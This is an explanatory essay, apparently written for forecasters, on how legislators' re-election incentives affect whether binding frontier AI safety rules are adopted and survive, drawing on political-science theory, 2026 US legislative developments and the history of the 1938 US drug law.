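# How electoral incentives shape government appetite for frontier AI safety rules

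## What is to be predicted, and the ideas needed

Frontier AI regulation governs the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These systems are very large computer models that can write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The main worries are that someone will use a model to mount an attack, or that a model will act outside its developer's control. People disagree about what the law should require. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government. A day earlier, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, had said that AI companies "can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

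Legislators will decide on frontier AI safety rules, and most of them want to be re-elected. Political scientists have spent half a century studying how that wish affects what legislators do, and a forecaster can use their work.

A forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that a legislature will adopt a binding safety rule by a given date and the chance that the rule, if adopted, will survive at something like its original strength. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a working rule exists at the end of the period, so a 40 per cent chance of adoption and an even chance of survival give only a 20 per cent chance. It helps to estimate the two separately because legislators tend to adopt such rules while the public is paying attention and can undo them later, when few people are.

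A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Statutes need a more precise definition, and California's law uses a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. This threshold is fairly easy to check but can become a less accurate measure of capability as training methods improve. A binding safety rule is a legal duty on a frontier developer that a public body or court can enforce. A commitment is voluntary if breaking it brings nothing worse than bad press, even if the company formally signed it.

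### The ladder of outcomes

"Regulating AI" can mean anything from a signed pledge to a permit requirement, so a forecast that a legislature will regulate AI is almost bound to come true. A useful forecast specifies how strict the measure will be.

| Rung | What the developer must do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary commitment | Nothing, in law | Complain in public |
| 2. Duty to disclose | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | Penalise silence or false statements |
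| 3. Mandatory testing or audit | Let an outsider examine the model or the company's practices | Penalise refusal and learn the result, but not stop the release |
| 4. Power to block a release | Hold back or withdraw a model on order | Stop a particular model; without an order, release is lawful |
| 5. Licence | Obtain approval before release | Withhold approval; without it, release is unlawful |

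Binding rules begin at the second rung. A measure's place on the ladder depends on the legal duty it imposes, so judging by the activity alone can mislead. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines under the accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). A company that misses that deadline breaks no law, so the audits stay on the lowest rung. In July the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits (NewsTalk 600 KCOL, *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence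 Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors there might do exactly the same work, but because the law requires it, it would count as the third rung.

If the agency does nothing, a developer can release a model under a power to block, but not under a licence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new proposal in Congress of each kind. The MONITOR Act would create a licence, while the draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

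A case from the summer of 2026 fits the ladder badly. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic then suspended both for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The administration also pushed OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model first to government-approved users, though a White House official quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) denied that OpenAI needed permission for the wider launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the episode formalised a practice of government approval before release. But President Trump's June order on frontier models expressly created no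 mandatory licence, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In effect this looks like the fourth rung, perhaps the fifth, but it should not count as a legislature adopting a rule. No legislator voted on it, so it isn't evidence of what legislators will publicly support, and officials undid the export restriction with a letter. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made a similar point about government testing of models. He thought the administration was already doing it informally, and told Roll Call that he wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

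### How legislators abandon a rule

Legislators seldom announce that they have stopped supporting a safety rule. They have less visible ways to withdraw support, several of which leave the rule in place in name only.

Weakening amendments come earliest. A committee can replace a bill's licence requirement with a duty to publish a plan. The title and sponsors stay the same, and the press release may too, so a forecaster should record the bill's rung when it is introduced and again at the final vote.

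Supporters of a law lose little on the day of the vote if its start date is delayed, since they can still say they passed it. The delay also gives opponents time to renew their opposition. Delay sometimes has a legitimate purpose, such as giving an agency time to hire staff and write standards, and even strong bills include it. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would begin only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

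Preemption, a national law's displacement of state laws on the same subject, can strengthen or weaken a state's rules. A federal audit requirement would strengthen the law in most states, which have no such requirement. A federal disclosure duty that also barred states from going further would move Illinois down a rung. The forecaster therefore has to compare what the federal text adds with what it removes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years. In September, Senate negotiators paired a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Businesses often support a bill only if it includes this sort of preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation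 and its fellow signatories asked instead for a federal floor, a minimum that states could exceed.

Funding also affects how much a rule constrains developers. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would make developers submit models before release to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", and a legislature could make it ineffective by understaffing the centre. Leaving terms undefined has much the same effect. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but the institute notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. Underfunding probably works differently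 under a licensing system, because a slow agency delays products and so gives developers a reason to want it better staffed.

Repeal is the most visible way to undo a law, and Colorado shows how it can combine with others. In May 2024 the state enacted a law on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by AI systems that help decide such things as who gets a job or a loan. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit, the first time it had directly taken part in litigation against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). On 14 May Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with another that starts on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Enforcement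 was still on hold in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). The Colorado act was not aimed at frontier developers, so it is of little use in estimating the odds for a frontier rule, but it shows that a law can be postponed, challenged in court and repealed before it ever applies to anyone.

### Credit, positions, blame and salience

Four ideas explain much of why legislators adopt rules and why they drop them. David Mayhew and Kent Weaver built well-known theories on the first three, but the ideas are familiar from ordinary life.

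Credit claiming is a politician's effort to be seen as the cause of something voters like. A mayor who cuts the ribbon on a new library is claiming credit for it. Position taking is saying what voters want to hear, or voting the way they want, whether or not it has any effect. A town councillor takes a position by signing a petition to save the local post office, knowing that the council has no say over post offices. Blame avoidance is acting to keep voters from holding a politician responsible for a loss. A head teacher who must cut a sports team and appoints a panel of parents to choose which one is avoiding blame in the same way.

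Salience is how much voters notice an issue and how much it affects their vote, as distinct from which side they take. Someone may sincerely prefer restaurants that use paper straws, but if they have never chosen a restaurant for that reason, the issue has almost no salience for them.

Salience determines whether opinion turns into an electoral payoff, meaning the votes a legislator expects to gain or lose by backing a rule rather than not backing it. In a hypothetical district of 300,000 voters, 70 per cent favour a safety rule and 20 per cent oppose it. If one supporter in a hundred would switch votes over the issue, backing the rule gains the legislator 2,100 votes. If one opponent in twenty would switch, backing it loses 3,000. The electoral payoff is then minus 900 votes, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one.

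Of the four, position taking is the most likely to mislead a forecaster, because from outside it looks like support. Roll Call reported in mid-September 2026 that members of Congress had been quick to express concern about AI and call for guardrails, but neither party had settled on a plan and no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day. A speech carries almost no political risk, while a recorded vote carries more, as does a party leader's decision to give a bill floor time. Johnson cited competition with China as the reason for preferring self-regulation, but whatever the motive, this preference may also help politicians avoid blame, because companies are more clearly responsible for a failure if they wrote the rules themselves.

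### How a bill becomes law in the United States

A bill in Congress first goes to a committee of members who specialise in its subject. The committee may amend the bill and vote to send it on, but most bills get no further. Clearing a committee is only weak evidence that a bill will pass. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor, where the whole chamber votes (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Party leaders control the floor schedule and can indefinitely delay a bill that many members like. In September, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing them for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

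The House passes bills by simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members take part. The 100-member Senate also passes bills by majority, but opponents can prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it, so a bill usually needs 60 votes. A special budget procedure requires only a majority, but it excludes provisions that are not chiefly about money, so a safety rule would probably not qualify. Leaders can also attach a measure to a bill that Congress feels bound to pass, such as the annual defence bill, although that bill normally needs 60 votes too. The Senate can also pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects, but a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in the autumn of 2026, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

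Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president may then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The veto matters for any forecast up to January 2029, when Trump's term ends, because he has called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and opposes new restrictions on American AI companies. Bills that have not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expire, and their sponsors must start again in a Congress under Democratic control.

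States can legislate without waiting for Congress. Most state legislatures have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and in many states one party holds both chambers and the governorship, which partly explains why states have moved first. A president cannot displace state laws by executive order alone. The law firm Manatt points out in *The Coming AI Preemption War* that it is federal law that preempts state law under the Constitution, and without an act of Congress the administration has to argue its case in court.

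As of December 2026, no federal statute places a binding safety rule on frontier developers. The national measures are the White House accord and a voluntary programme that lets government evaluators examine a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Illinois also requires audits. In January, the Attorney General's memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The three most serious bills now before Congress would all let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

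### Counting the cases that came to nothing

Many famous safety laws followed a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm or scandal that draws public and political attention to a problem. This does not show that a bad enough AI disaster will produce a law, because it leaves out the disasters that no law followed. Suppose that over some decades a country suffers 100 disasters from new products and passes ten safety laws, nine of them soon after a disaster and each after a different one. Disasters preceded 90 per cent of the laws, but someone forecasting what will follow a disaster needs the share of disasters that led to a law, which is 9 per cent. The forecaster also needs to compare that figure with how often such laws pass in years without a disaster.

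Studying only the successes thus exaggerates the power of disasters, possibly by a great deal. Successful cases remain useful for showing how a disaster helped a bill pass, including who changed sides and what the sponsors gave up to win them over. To estimate the odds, a forecaster also has to count failed bills and harms that legislators ignored. The ignored harms are harder to find, since an accident that led to no hearing or bill leaves little trace in a legislature's records, so court files and old newspapers are better sources.

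The American autumn of 2026 belongs in such a count. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that, after a summer of AI incidents and alarming warnings from within the industry, bipartisan Senate talks stalled in late September, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Attention was high, but no federal law passed before the vote. It would be premature to count the episode as a failure, though, because some safety laws pass years after the event that prompted them. To count cases consistently, a forecaster should fix a period in advance, say two years from the event, and apply it to every case, even if a bill still looks promising when the period ends.

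## Working out who would get the credit and who the blame

A forecaster can start with how often legislatures have acted in past cases, then adjust that rate for a particular bill by working out how voters will treat the legislators who back it. Most research on this begins with David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), in which he asked how members of Congress would behave if they wanted only re-election. Mayhew knew they had other goals too, but members who lose their seats can no longer pursue those goals in Congress.

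### What legislators do to win votes

Mayhew sorted the ways members of Congress seek votes into advertising, credit claiming and position taking. Advertising means spreading one's name and a pleasant image with little or no mention of issues, as in a newsletter or a school visit. Credit claiming is harder, because voters have to believe that the member personally made the government do something. Few voters will believe that one member out of 535 was responsible for a national law, so members prefer benefits small enough for one person to have plausibly obtained, such as a bridge or a research grant. Position taking requires no result, so the member has little reason to care whether the law works.

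Most legislators can claim little credit for a binding safety rule on frontier developers, because it applies nationally and delivers no particular benefit to any one district. Its chief sponsors can claim to have caused it, but nearly everyone else who votes for it is taking a position. This should make bills weaker. A member who only needs to be seen voting for AI safety gains about as much from a disclosure duty as from a licensing requirement, and the disclosure duty provokes less opposition. The member also gains little from checking afterwards whether the agency has enough staff.

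### Why blame can outweigh credit

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and only secondarily want to claim credit for popular ones, because voters have a negativity bias and are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. Suppose a bill takes $100 from each of 1,000 voters and gives $100 to each of another 1,000. If 60 of the losers turn against their representative and 30 of the winners become supporters, the representative loses a net 30 votes, although the district as a whole has lost no money.

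In Weaver's account, whether blame avoidance dominates depends on how constituents see a policy's costs and benefits. When they see large benefits for some and little cost to anyone, politicians compete for the credit. When they see large costs for some, politicians try to avoid the blame, even if others gain a great deal, because of negativity bias. When they see little of either, politicians are free to pursue what they consider good policy.

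In ordinary times, most legislators probably have little electoral reason to support or oppose a frontier AI rule, because its costs fall on a handful of companies and its benefits are spread thinly over everyone. They can follow party leaders or their own judgement. A member whose district has a developer's headquarters, or hopes for a large data centre, faces visible costs and would rather not vote at all. After a serious incident, many more voters see a benefit in such a rule, and for a while members can compete for the credit.

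Weaver listed eight strategies for avoiding blame. Each has a counterpart for a legislator facing an AI bill.

| Weaver's strategy | What the politician does | A matching move on an AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keeps the choice from coming up | Leaves the bill off the floor schedule |
| Redefine the issue | Finds a version of the question that hurts less | Offers a rival bill confined to child safety |
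| Throw good money after bad | Spends to shield constituents from a loss | Adds grants to help smaller developers comply |
| Pass the buck | Makes someone else decide | Leaves the Commerce Department to define a dangerous model |
| Find a scapegoat | Blames someone else | Attacks the company, or the last administration, after an incident |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Joins the popular side once it is clear | Votes yes on the floor after resisting in committee |
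| Circle the wagons | Spreads the blame over everyone | Folds the rule into the annual defence bill |
| "Stop me before I kill again" | Gives up the power to choose | Writes in a threshold that triggers the duty automatically |

These moves affect a bill's chances differently. Keeping a bill off the agenda stops it, while passing the buck can help it pass, since members can vote for safety without deciding what is unsafe. When members jump on the bandwagon, a bill that looked hopeless for months can pass by a huge majority. The AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 but stalled before reaching the House floor may have been deliberately kept off the agenda, though a crowded calendar would look the same from outside.

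Timing helps predict which strategy officeholders will use. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) distinguishes what they do before a blameworthy event from what they do once the public is angry. Beforehand, they try to keep the issue off the agenda and shift responsibility elsewhere, partly so they can blame someone else later. So before a serious AI incident, a forecaster should look for votes that are never held and new commissions, and afterwards for scapegoats and politicians who newly support safety rules.

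Politicians also try to get each other blamed. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, described how polarised parties, close national contests and outside campaign money all reward attacks on opponents in American politics. A party that expects to be in a stronger position after the next election has little reason to compromise before it. Weaver was fairly pessimistic about the ways out. Commissions have failed far more often than they have succeeded, and work best where the parties are not far apart on substance. Politicians can override automatic triggers, as they did in Sweden and Germany when they softened automatic pension cuts in the run-up to elections. They could weaken an automatic threshold in an AI law in the same way.

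### What voters can trace

A legislator need not fear a harm that voters cannot connect to anything the legislator did. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold called this connection traceability. It requires that voters notice an effect, that they can identify a government action that plausibly caused it, and that the legislator made a visible contribution to that action, such as a recorded vote. Challengers and interest groups will gladly trace the connection for voters, which is why legislators worry about votes that hardly anyone notices at the time.

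The harms of having a safety rule are easier to trace than the harms of not having one. If a developer closes an office and blames a new licensing law, people in the district can see the closure, they know which law the company means, and their representative's vote is on record. If Congress instead lets the licensing bill die in committee and a criminal then uses a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm is plain, but the government's part in it was a failure to act, and most members never voted on the bill.

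Sponsors can narrow that gap by forcing a recorded vote, even one they expect to lose, and party leaders can protect their members by preventing it. Timing also matters. Hinterleitner and Sager cite Arnold's point that politicians like policies whose benefits arrive early and whose costs come later or are spread widely. The costs of a safety rule normally come early and fall on a few, while its benefits come later. An 18-month delay like the one in the SAFE AI Act at least moves the costs further from the vote.

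Arnold's idea is plausible and very widely used, but researchers have seldom tested it directly. The preprint *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* notes this gap and tries to fill it with two survey experiments.

Morris Fiorina's *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1982) argues that one attraction of handing decisions to an agency, rather than writing detailed rules into a statute, is that it shifts responsibility. Voters who dislike a decision blame the officials who made it, and the legislator who created the agency can take up their complaint. Delegation also reduces the credit legislators receive, so it helps them only if it removes more blame than credit. Suppose legislators who support a rule would gain 1,000 votes from its benefits and lose 1,200 over its costs if they wrote every detail themselves, a net loss of 200. If delegating cut the credit to 600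 votes and the blame to 400, they would gain 200 votes overall.

The two strictest designs, the power to block a release and the licence, both delegate decisions to an agency, so legislators may find them easier to vote for than their strictness suggests. But legislators who have kept their distance from an agency's decisions are also free to attack it later, for instance by cutting its budget, when it holds up a popular product.

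### Harms that nobody sees

The best-known evidence on how voters treat prevention concerns natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. The damage came from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes, and the spending was split into relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. Their regressions compared each county with itself over time and removed the national swing in each election, so a county that always votes Republican or floods every spring does not distort the result. They also controlled for the amount of damage and the incumbent party's previous vote share.

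In counties where disaster relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a head, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 on average. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on the vote was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yet preparedness spending did reduce damage. A 1 per cent increase over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so spending about $6.7 million more saved about $49.4 million. Each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage within a single cycle, and about $15 once Healy and Malhotra counted later years, allowing for interest and wear. These are averages, and an additional project might prevent less damage per dollar. Still, over the period the federal government spent nearly sixteen times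 as much on relief as on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra then tested whether voters failed to reward projects because a later president collects the credit. If that were the reason, projects begun and finished within one term should have earned some reward, but they earned none. Voters did not respond to the largest projects either. The form of the benefit did matter, since direct relief payments to individuals gained votes while collective relief, such as clearing debris, had no measurable effect.

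Politicians will find it very hard to claim credit for a frontier safety rule. It gives voters no direct payment, and if it prevents an attack, they cannot see what would have happened without it. A long quiet period may even make the rule look unnecessary, while companies continue to complain about its cost. This threatens a rule's survival more than its adoption, because supporters can claim some credit when it passes but very little in later years. Mandatory incident reporting may help somewhat, because a published record of near misses gives the rule's defenders evidence to cite.

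Many voters want governments to prevent disasters. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 per cent preferred relief. They also described hypothetical governors seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Voters also approved nine of eleven state referendums devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022, slightly above the usual rate for referendums of that type.

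The two studies can be reconciled. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what each governor had done, but few voters find this out in a real election. People may value prevention and still not reward it, because they don't know who paid for it. For an AI rule, publicity therefore matters more than persuasion, and a poll showing majority support is weak evidence that the rule will win votes. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

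### A formula for the electoral payoff

A forecaster can put these ideas together in one line, counting everything in votes:

payoff = C + pB − M

C is the credit a legislator gets now for backing the rule. p is the chance of a traceable harm before the next election, and B is the blame avoided if that harm occurs, meaning the votes the legislator would have lost by opposing the rule. M is the number of votes lost to opponents' money and to claims that the rule will destroy jobs. A positive payoff means that backing the rule helps the legislator. In *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, Twight (1991) also joined the two motives in a single theory and used it to examine US asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s.

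The table applies the formula to two districts with 300,000 votes each. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Safe seat | Marginal seat |
|---|---|---|
| C: credit now | 600 | 1,500 |
| p: chance of a traceable harm | 5% | 5% |
| B: blame avoided if it happens | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| M: votes lost to money and job claims | 500 | 4,500 |
| **Payoff** | **+400** | **−2,400** |
| Margin at the last election | 90,000 | 3,000 |

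C + B − M is 600 + 300 − 500 = 400 in the safe seat and 1,500 + 600 − 4,500 = −2,400 in the marginal seat. C and B are larger in the marginal seat because more voters there are open to changing sides. M increases the most because outside groups spend where they might change the result.

How much each answer matters depends on the margins. A voter who switches to the rival moves the margin by two, so the marginal member's lead would disappear if 1,500 voters switched. If 2,400 did, that member would lose the seat, other things being equal. A gain or loss of 400 votes would barely affect the safe member.

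For the marginal member, M needs the smallest proportional change to make the payoff positive. If the other terms stay fixed, M has to fall below 2,100, a cut of a little over half. To have the same effect, C would have to rise above 3,900, more than two and a half times its present value, or either p or B would have to grow more than fivefold. On these figures, offsetting the opposition's advertising does more to move a marginal member than warning voters about a future catastrophe.

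If an actual incident doubled C to 3,000 and raised p to 15 per cent, the payoff would be 3,000 + 1,800 − 4,500, or plus 300, even if the opposition spent as much as before. The payoff would turn negative again as attention faded, and a forecaster should expect amendments and delays at that point.

The probability p is the chance of a harm multiplied by the chance that voters trace it. A 20 per cent chance of serious harm and a one-in-four chance of tracing it give the 5 per cent in the table. A recorded vote can raise p by making a harm easier to trace, even if the danger stays the same. A longer term also raises p. At 2.5 per cent a year, p is about 5 per cent over a representative's two-year term and 14 per cent over a senator's six, though by the sixth year voters may have forgotten a harm from the first.

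Members in safe seats often have to worry most about the primary, in which a party's voters choose its candidate. Weaver's 2013 paper described the threat of a primary challenge as a real constraint, especially on Republicans. For these seats, the forecaster should repeat the calculation for primary voters alone. There are fewer of them, so the same advertising budget reaches a larger share. If a challenger's backers increased M from 500 to 2,000 and nothing else changed, the member's payoff would fall from 400 to -1,100, which could matter in a close primary.

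The formula should use the numbers the legislator believes. Hinterleitner and Sager stress that officeholders respond to the threat they perceive, whether or not it is real. A research note, *On credit and blame* (2017), urged scholars to study blame from the public's side as well as the official's, and a forecaster needs both. Voter surveys help predict what will happen to members who vote for a rule. But members vote based on what they expect to happen, and their own remarks and their leaders' scheduling decisions are better evidence of those expectations.

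### How well negativity bias holds up

If negativity bias governed voting, B would usually be much larger than C for changes of similar size. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. *Risky business?* (Lee, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) counted the laws that expanded or cut pensions and unemployment protection in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957 to 2014. It compared the yearly totals of expansions and cutbacks with the government's average poll rating a year later, controlling for the state of the economy and the time since the last election.

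In Britain, each pension cutback went with a loss of about 1.2 percentage points and each expansion with a gain of 0.7. For unemployment protection, the gain with an expansion (2.3 points) was larger than the loss with a cutback (0.6). In Denmark, pension cutbacks went with a loss of about 0.4 points and expansions with a gain of 0.9, but unemployment reforms did not fit the pattern. Lee and colleagues concluded that rewards and punishments are roughly the same size, and that an expansion can make up for a cutback in the same year. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, had already noted that recent studies found no systematic punishment of governments for cutting welfare.

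These are rough estimates. The full British models use only 53 years of data, and their standard errors are unreliable because they rest on just two clusters, one for each governing party. A deeper problem is that governments choose their cuts. If they avoid the ones voters would hate most, the remaining cuts will look fairly safe, as a theory of blame avoidance would predict. Lee and colleagues suggest that negativity bias does not translate directly into votes, but they do not claim to have disproved it as a psychological fact.

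Healy and Malhotra's figures also offer little support for the theory. Once they accounted for relief spending, disaster damage had no clear effect on the vote for the president's party, although the estimate was negative and roughly doubled when they looked only at the year before the election. Voters rewarded relief spending more reliably than they punished damage, so a forecaster should not assume that B is many times C. Compensation also deserves more attention than Weaver's theory might suggest, because a safety rule packaged with something voters can see and like may be more appealing in a marginal seat than the rule alone.

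Elected executives may keep more support by accepting blame than by deflecting it. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) ran survey experiments in which people read about a crisis and, depending on their group, saw an elected executive accept the blame, deflect it or do neither. Executives who accepted it kept the most support, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. Deflecting blame either had no effect or did harm.

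The result applies most clearly to presidents and governors. A single representative among 435 has far less reason to admit a mistake, and a survey experiment cannot show how voters would respond to an admission after months of hostile advertising. But if the result carries over to legislators, a member who voted against a safety rule could win back some support after a disaster by admitting the mistake. That would reduce B and weaken the electoral reason to vote for the rule beforehand.

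### When conviction outweighs re-election

Members of Congress also want influence in their chamber, a good reputation and laws they believe in. One can add conviction to the formula by measuring it as the number of votes a member would give up to get the law he or she wants. The safe member in the table could lose 40,000 voters to the rival and still win, while the marginal member could lose fewer than 1,500. Conviction should therefore explain more of the voting in safe seats, among members who are retiring, and on bills that too few voters notice for the payoff to matter.

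A member's own view of policy need not favour safety rules. A member who thinks officials cannot judge an AI model will oppose a licence even where backing it would win votes. Organised interests can also have influence that M does not capture, because they offer party funds and later careers as well as advertisements. Hinterleitner and Sager note that powerful groups sometimes press so hard that officeholders cannot put their standing with voters first.

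The best available sign of a member's conviction is their record from before the issue became popular. Keeping a position after it has gone from winning votes to losing them is stronger evidence than any speech. Retiring members allow a rough check on the whole approach. If they vote on AI bills much like similar colleagues who are running again, re-election probably explains less than the formula implies, and the forecaster should give more weight to party and ideology.

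## Judging from drug regulation whether a disaster will produce a law

After a serious incident, a marginal legislator can gain rather than lose politically by supporting safety rules, but only while voters are following the issue. Whether a law follows depends largely on what legislators can finish in that time. American drug regulation is unusually good evidence of this. Congress greatly strengthened the drug laws in 1938 and 1962, each time within a year of a medical disaster, yet for much of the 1930s it did nothing about other products that were killing and blinding people.

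### How attention rises and falls

Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, experts know about a problem but the public ignores it. Then an event alarms people, who are also confident that the government can fix the problem. Next they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and eventually another issue replaces this one. Agencies that the government created during the alarm usually outlast it, so reformers have a strong reason to act before voters start thinking about costs.

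John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that alarm achieves little without a proposal. Kingdon thought a law becomes possible when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a proposal ready and political conditions are favourable, all at the same time. He called this a policy window. Specialists often have a solution long before anyone is interested, and wait for a problem to attach it to. Most windows close quickly. Some open on a schedule, for instance when a law is about to expire and Congress has to renew it.

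Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined which events create opportunities for policy change. It defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the risk of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Birkland compared several kinds of disaster and found that their effect depended on who was organised to make use of them. Scientists and engineers pressed for safety measures after earthquakes. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and Congress paid less attention to preventing hurricane damage.

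### The elixir deaths of 1937

Until 1938, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked under a 1906 law that let it act against false labels and contaminated products but did not require companies to test drugs before selling them. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a replacement in June 1933. Cavers (1939), who helped draft the bill, thought there was seldom reason to doubt that Congress would pass some law, according to his history of it, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The fight was over how much of the consumer protection would survive.

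Food and drug businesses were so widely spread that every representative had some in their district, and publishers feared for their advertising revenue. In the spring of 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to limit the FDA's power to seize mislabelled goods in many places at once. The House passed its own version in June 1936 by 151 to 27. The next day it rejected a compromise with the Senate by 190 to 70 because the compromise gave the FDA some control over advertising. Copeland started again with a new bill in January 1937. The Senate passed it in March, but the House did nothing with it for the rest of the year.

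That summer a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for streptococcal infections. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

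On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients were dying. Its laboratory identified the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work tracing the bottles. They searched thousands of order slips and found 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities jailed him. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The rest killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, gave a toll of at least 73 and perhaps more than 90.

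The FDA could seize the bottles only because "elixir" implied the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal power to recover it. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, immediately used this absurdity to argue for a new law.

Copeland's pending bill would probably not have prevented the deaths either, because it would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the drug only once it was on sale. So Copeland introduced a separate bill to forbid the sale of a new drug until the government had found it "not unsafe", and the Senate passed it in May 1938 without debate. A similar clause by Representative Virgil Chapman went into the pending bill, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June, about eight months after the first reports of deaths.

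*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) examines the 1938 Act against the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event rouses the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. The FDA's own history, *Part II*, follows that narrative, crediting public outcry with both reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the bill through Congress. Cavers's evidence supports the first claim better than the second. He counted one front-page story on the bill in the New York Times in five years, and it ran only because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Few of the newspaper readers who knew about the deaths can have known how their representative was voting.

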